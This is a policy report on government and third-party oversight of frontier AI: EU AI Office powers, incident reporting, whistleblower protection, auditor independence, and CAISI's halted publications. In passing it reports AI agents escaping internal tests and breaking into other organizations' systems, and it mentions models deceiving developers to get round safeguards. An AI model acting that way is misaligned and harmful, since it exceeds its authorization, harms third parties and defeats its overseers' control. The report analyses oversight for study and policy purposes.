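### A legal power to demand access

The European Union has gone furthest in replacing voluntary access with a legal duty. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and require changes to them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the AI Office to a risk, which makes it harder for officials to avoid awkward questions about it.

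These powers mostly determine whether anyone can study a model. They don't control how the Commission words its conclusions or require it to publish what it learns.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organizations' systems during the summer.

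A legal duty to report incidents can leave regulators without a full picture, partly because companies can't report what they haven't noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the EU's AI Act requires. But she said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

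The Commission sent the two companies further questions on 6 November and had their replies by 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information, the mildest of the Commission's powers.

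It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and lawyers dispute its reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Zhang Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap because legislators had finished products in mind, not models that could do damage before they were sold. A Commission official said that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model gets out and affects the European market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks from their development.

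Under the narrow reading, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before the AI Office had any right to examine it. Even under the official's reading, the office could act only after an escape.

Legal power also attracts pressure from foreign governments. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States, and Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A developer that can no longer refuse access could ask its own government to complain. Nobody has shown that such pressure has slowed the Commission.

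### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These deadlines help officials learn of a failure in time to include it in an assessment.

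The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that entered a health insurance portal without hurting anyone might not qualify. The state will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027, without naming companies, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the system works.

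SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A much broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He later tried to speed it through the Senate, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

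Neither measure is designed for a government tester whose superiors suppress a report. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, and since 2012 it has protected those who disclose censorship of research if they reasonably believe the censorship would break the law or seriously endanger the public. That fits a suppressed AI evaluation quite well. But in February 2025 Trump fired the head of the office that investigates retaliation. The two former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* asked for anonymity to protect CAISI's current staff from repercussions, so they evidently did not trust the law to protect those staff.

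Governments can also stop these safeguards from becoming law. A Utah bill would have required incident reports within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The lawmakers may also have had other reasons for not passing it.

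Congress could strengthen or weaken the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans and a Democrat proposed in July, would require incident reports and independent audits nationwide (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing their own. In November, Lori Trahan, the Democrat, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government still makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

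### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive their reports.

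The accord's external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could therefore approve weak controls that worked as the company designed them. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four commitments requires publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method.

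The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Their engineers know the systems best, but the companies would be setting the standards they are later assessed against. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual third-party safety audits, and California has passed laws for validating AI auditors. These laws are too new to have much of a record. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and can watch a model during training. They could catch dangers that a test of the finished model would miss, but daily contact with the company also creates the conditions for Kwak's cultural capture. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or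 dismiss them.

Outside testers can also make mistakes. KultureGeek reports that Claude was able to attack three organizations after a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave it real internet access.

#### What happened to credit ratings?

Credit-rating agencies are the best-studied example of assessors chosen and paid by the party they assess. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the highest grade. Investors paid for the grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

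Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap to compare the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its grades rose to match, and they rose most for bonds on which it could expect to earn more in fees.

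The results were worse for complicated products. Griffin and Tang studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of loans that banks cut into safer and riskier slices. One leading rating agency often gave the top grade, AAA, to more of a bundle than its own model supported, and the bundles where it exceeded the model by the most later had the worst downgrades. On average, the AAA slices had only enough protection for a grade of BBB, which is just above junk.

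Covitz and Harrison studied changes in corporate bond ratings and concluded that rating agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed their conflict of interest. This is plausible for ordinary bonds, where an agency has many customers and investors soon notice its mistakes. But AI auditors would have perhaps half a dozen large customers, and the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. Losing one customer could ruin an auditor much sooner than being found too lenient would.

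An American bill from October 2026 would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the result, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News, relaying Reuters and Politico. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an evaluation. That would be a real improvement on the accord, but the rule on pay leaves out the main lesson from credit ratings, which is that a company doesn't need to buy a particular grade if it can choose among the graders.

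Suppose three auditors report honestly, but each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. A company that asks all three for a preliminary opinion, and then hires whichever is most favourable, has a 66% chance of getting a clean report (1 − 0.7³). The flaw is more than twice as likely to go unreported as with one auditor chosen at random. More competition between auditors raises the chance further, to 88% with six.

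#### Can someone else choose the auditor?

The obvious remedy is to have a third party assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

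The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of the 473 factories in the study, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accuracy. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

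The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign rating agencies to complicated securities. The final law replaced this with a study, and the regulator never adopted the system. Industry opposition was one reason, but assignment also has drawbacks, since an agency that gets work by lottery has less reason to become good at it.

That objection is stronger for AI, because very few organizations can test a frontier model competently. A state could start by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning two at a time and having CAISI repeat a sample of their tests. It could also require companies to disclose every auditor they consult, including any they dismiss. This would expose companies that shop for a favourable opinion, while still letting them choose their auditor.

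### Would these rules have kept CAISI publishing?

The reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing model assessments is a useful test of the safeguards. The centre kept evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times, so it should have had results to release. In the following months it published assessments of Chinese models but not of American ones. The table assumes that the reports about the halt are accurate and that each rule was already in force.

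| Rule | Effect on the halt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed release dates | A missed date would have exposed the halt at once | Some reports would be rushed |
| Scientific-integrity policy | Probably none | Small |
| Independence in law | White House officials could have asked for a halt but not ordered one | Harder coordination with security agencies |
| Publication by default, with a 90-day limit | Redacted reports by early September | Hints for attackers, and some refusals by companies |
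| Legal power to demand access | None directly, but less fear of offending developers | Companies might offer only the legal minimum |
| Whistleblower protection | Perhaps a named witness instead of anonymous ones | Some risk of leaking secret details |
| Outside auditors | None, unless the auditors could publish | Dependence on the companies |

A rule requiring publication by default would have made the most difference. Officials could still have delayed a report while they put the new executive order into effect, but if they gave the instruction by 9 June, a 90-day limit on delays would have expired by 7 September. The rule would have to be a statute, because the people who ordered the halt could have waived an internal policy. It would also have to require an unclassified summary, or officials could use the order's provision for classified testing to keep everything secret.

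Publishing a summary of test results poses a security risk, though probably a modest one. Security agencies had good reason to want control over tests of models that can break into networks, and in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies. But a summary can give a model's score on a simulated attack without explaining how the model got in, and the report on Kimi K3 did this. A foreign government might learn from a summary which American model was most worth stealing, though it could guess that from the companies' own announcements.

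Ninety days is also short enough for the summary to be useful. A hospital that read in September what an American model could do in June would still have at least a month before anyone could download a similar model, based on UK AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind.

The cost to access could be larger. Suppose that companies let CAISI test ten models a year if it publishes nothing, but only six if it must publish everything. The public would learn about six models instead of none, while four would go untested and any dangerous flaws in them might go unrepaired. If private testing had been fixing most of the serious flaws, the rule could do more harm than good. (The numbers are illustrative. OpenAI's campaign for a stronger CAISI suggests that refusals might be fewer.)

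A legal power to demand access would remove most of that drawback, so this power and a duty to publish work much better together than either does alone. The power would also protect an independent CAISI from the White House. If access were only voluntary, the Office of the National Cyber Director could ask companies to take their models to the NSA instead, much as it reportedly asked them to keep new models from Britain's testers. CAISI would then still be free to publish, but it would have no new findings about American models.
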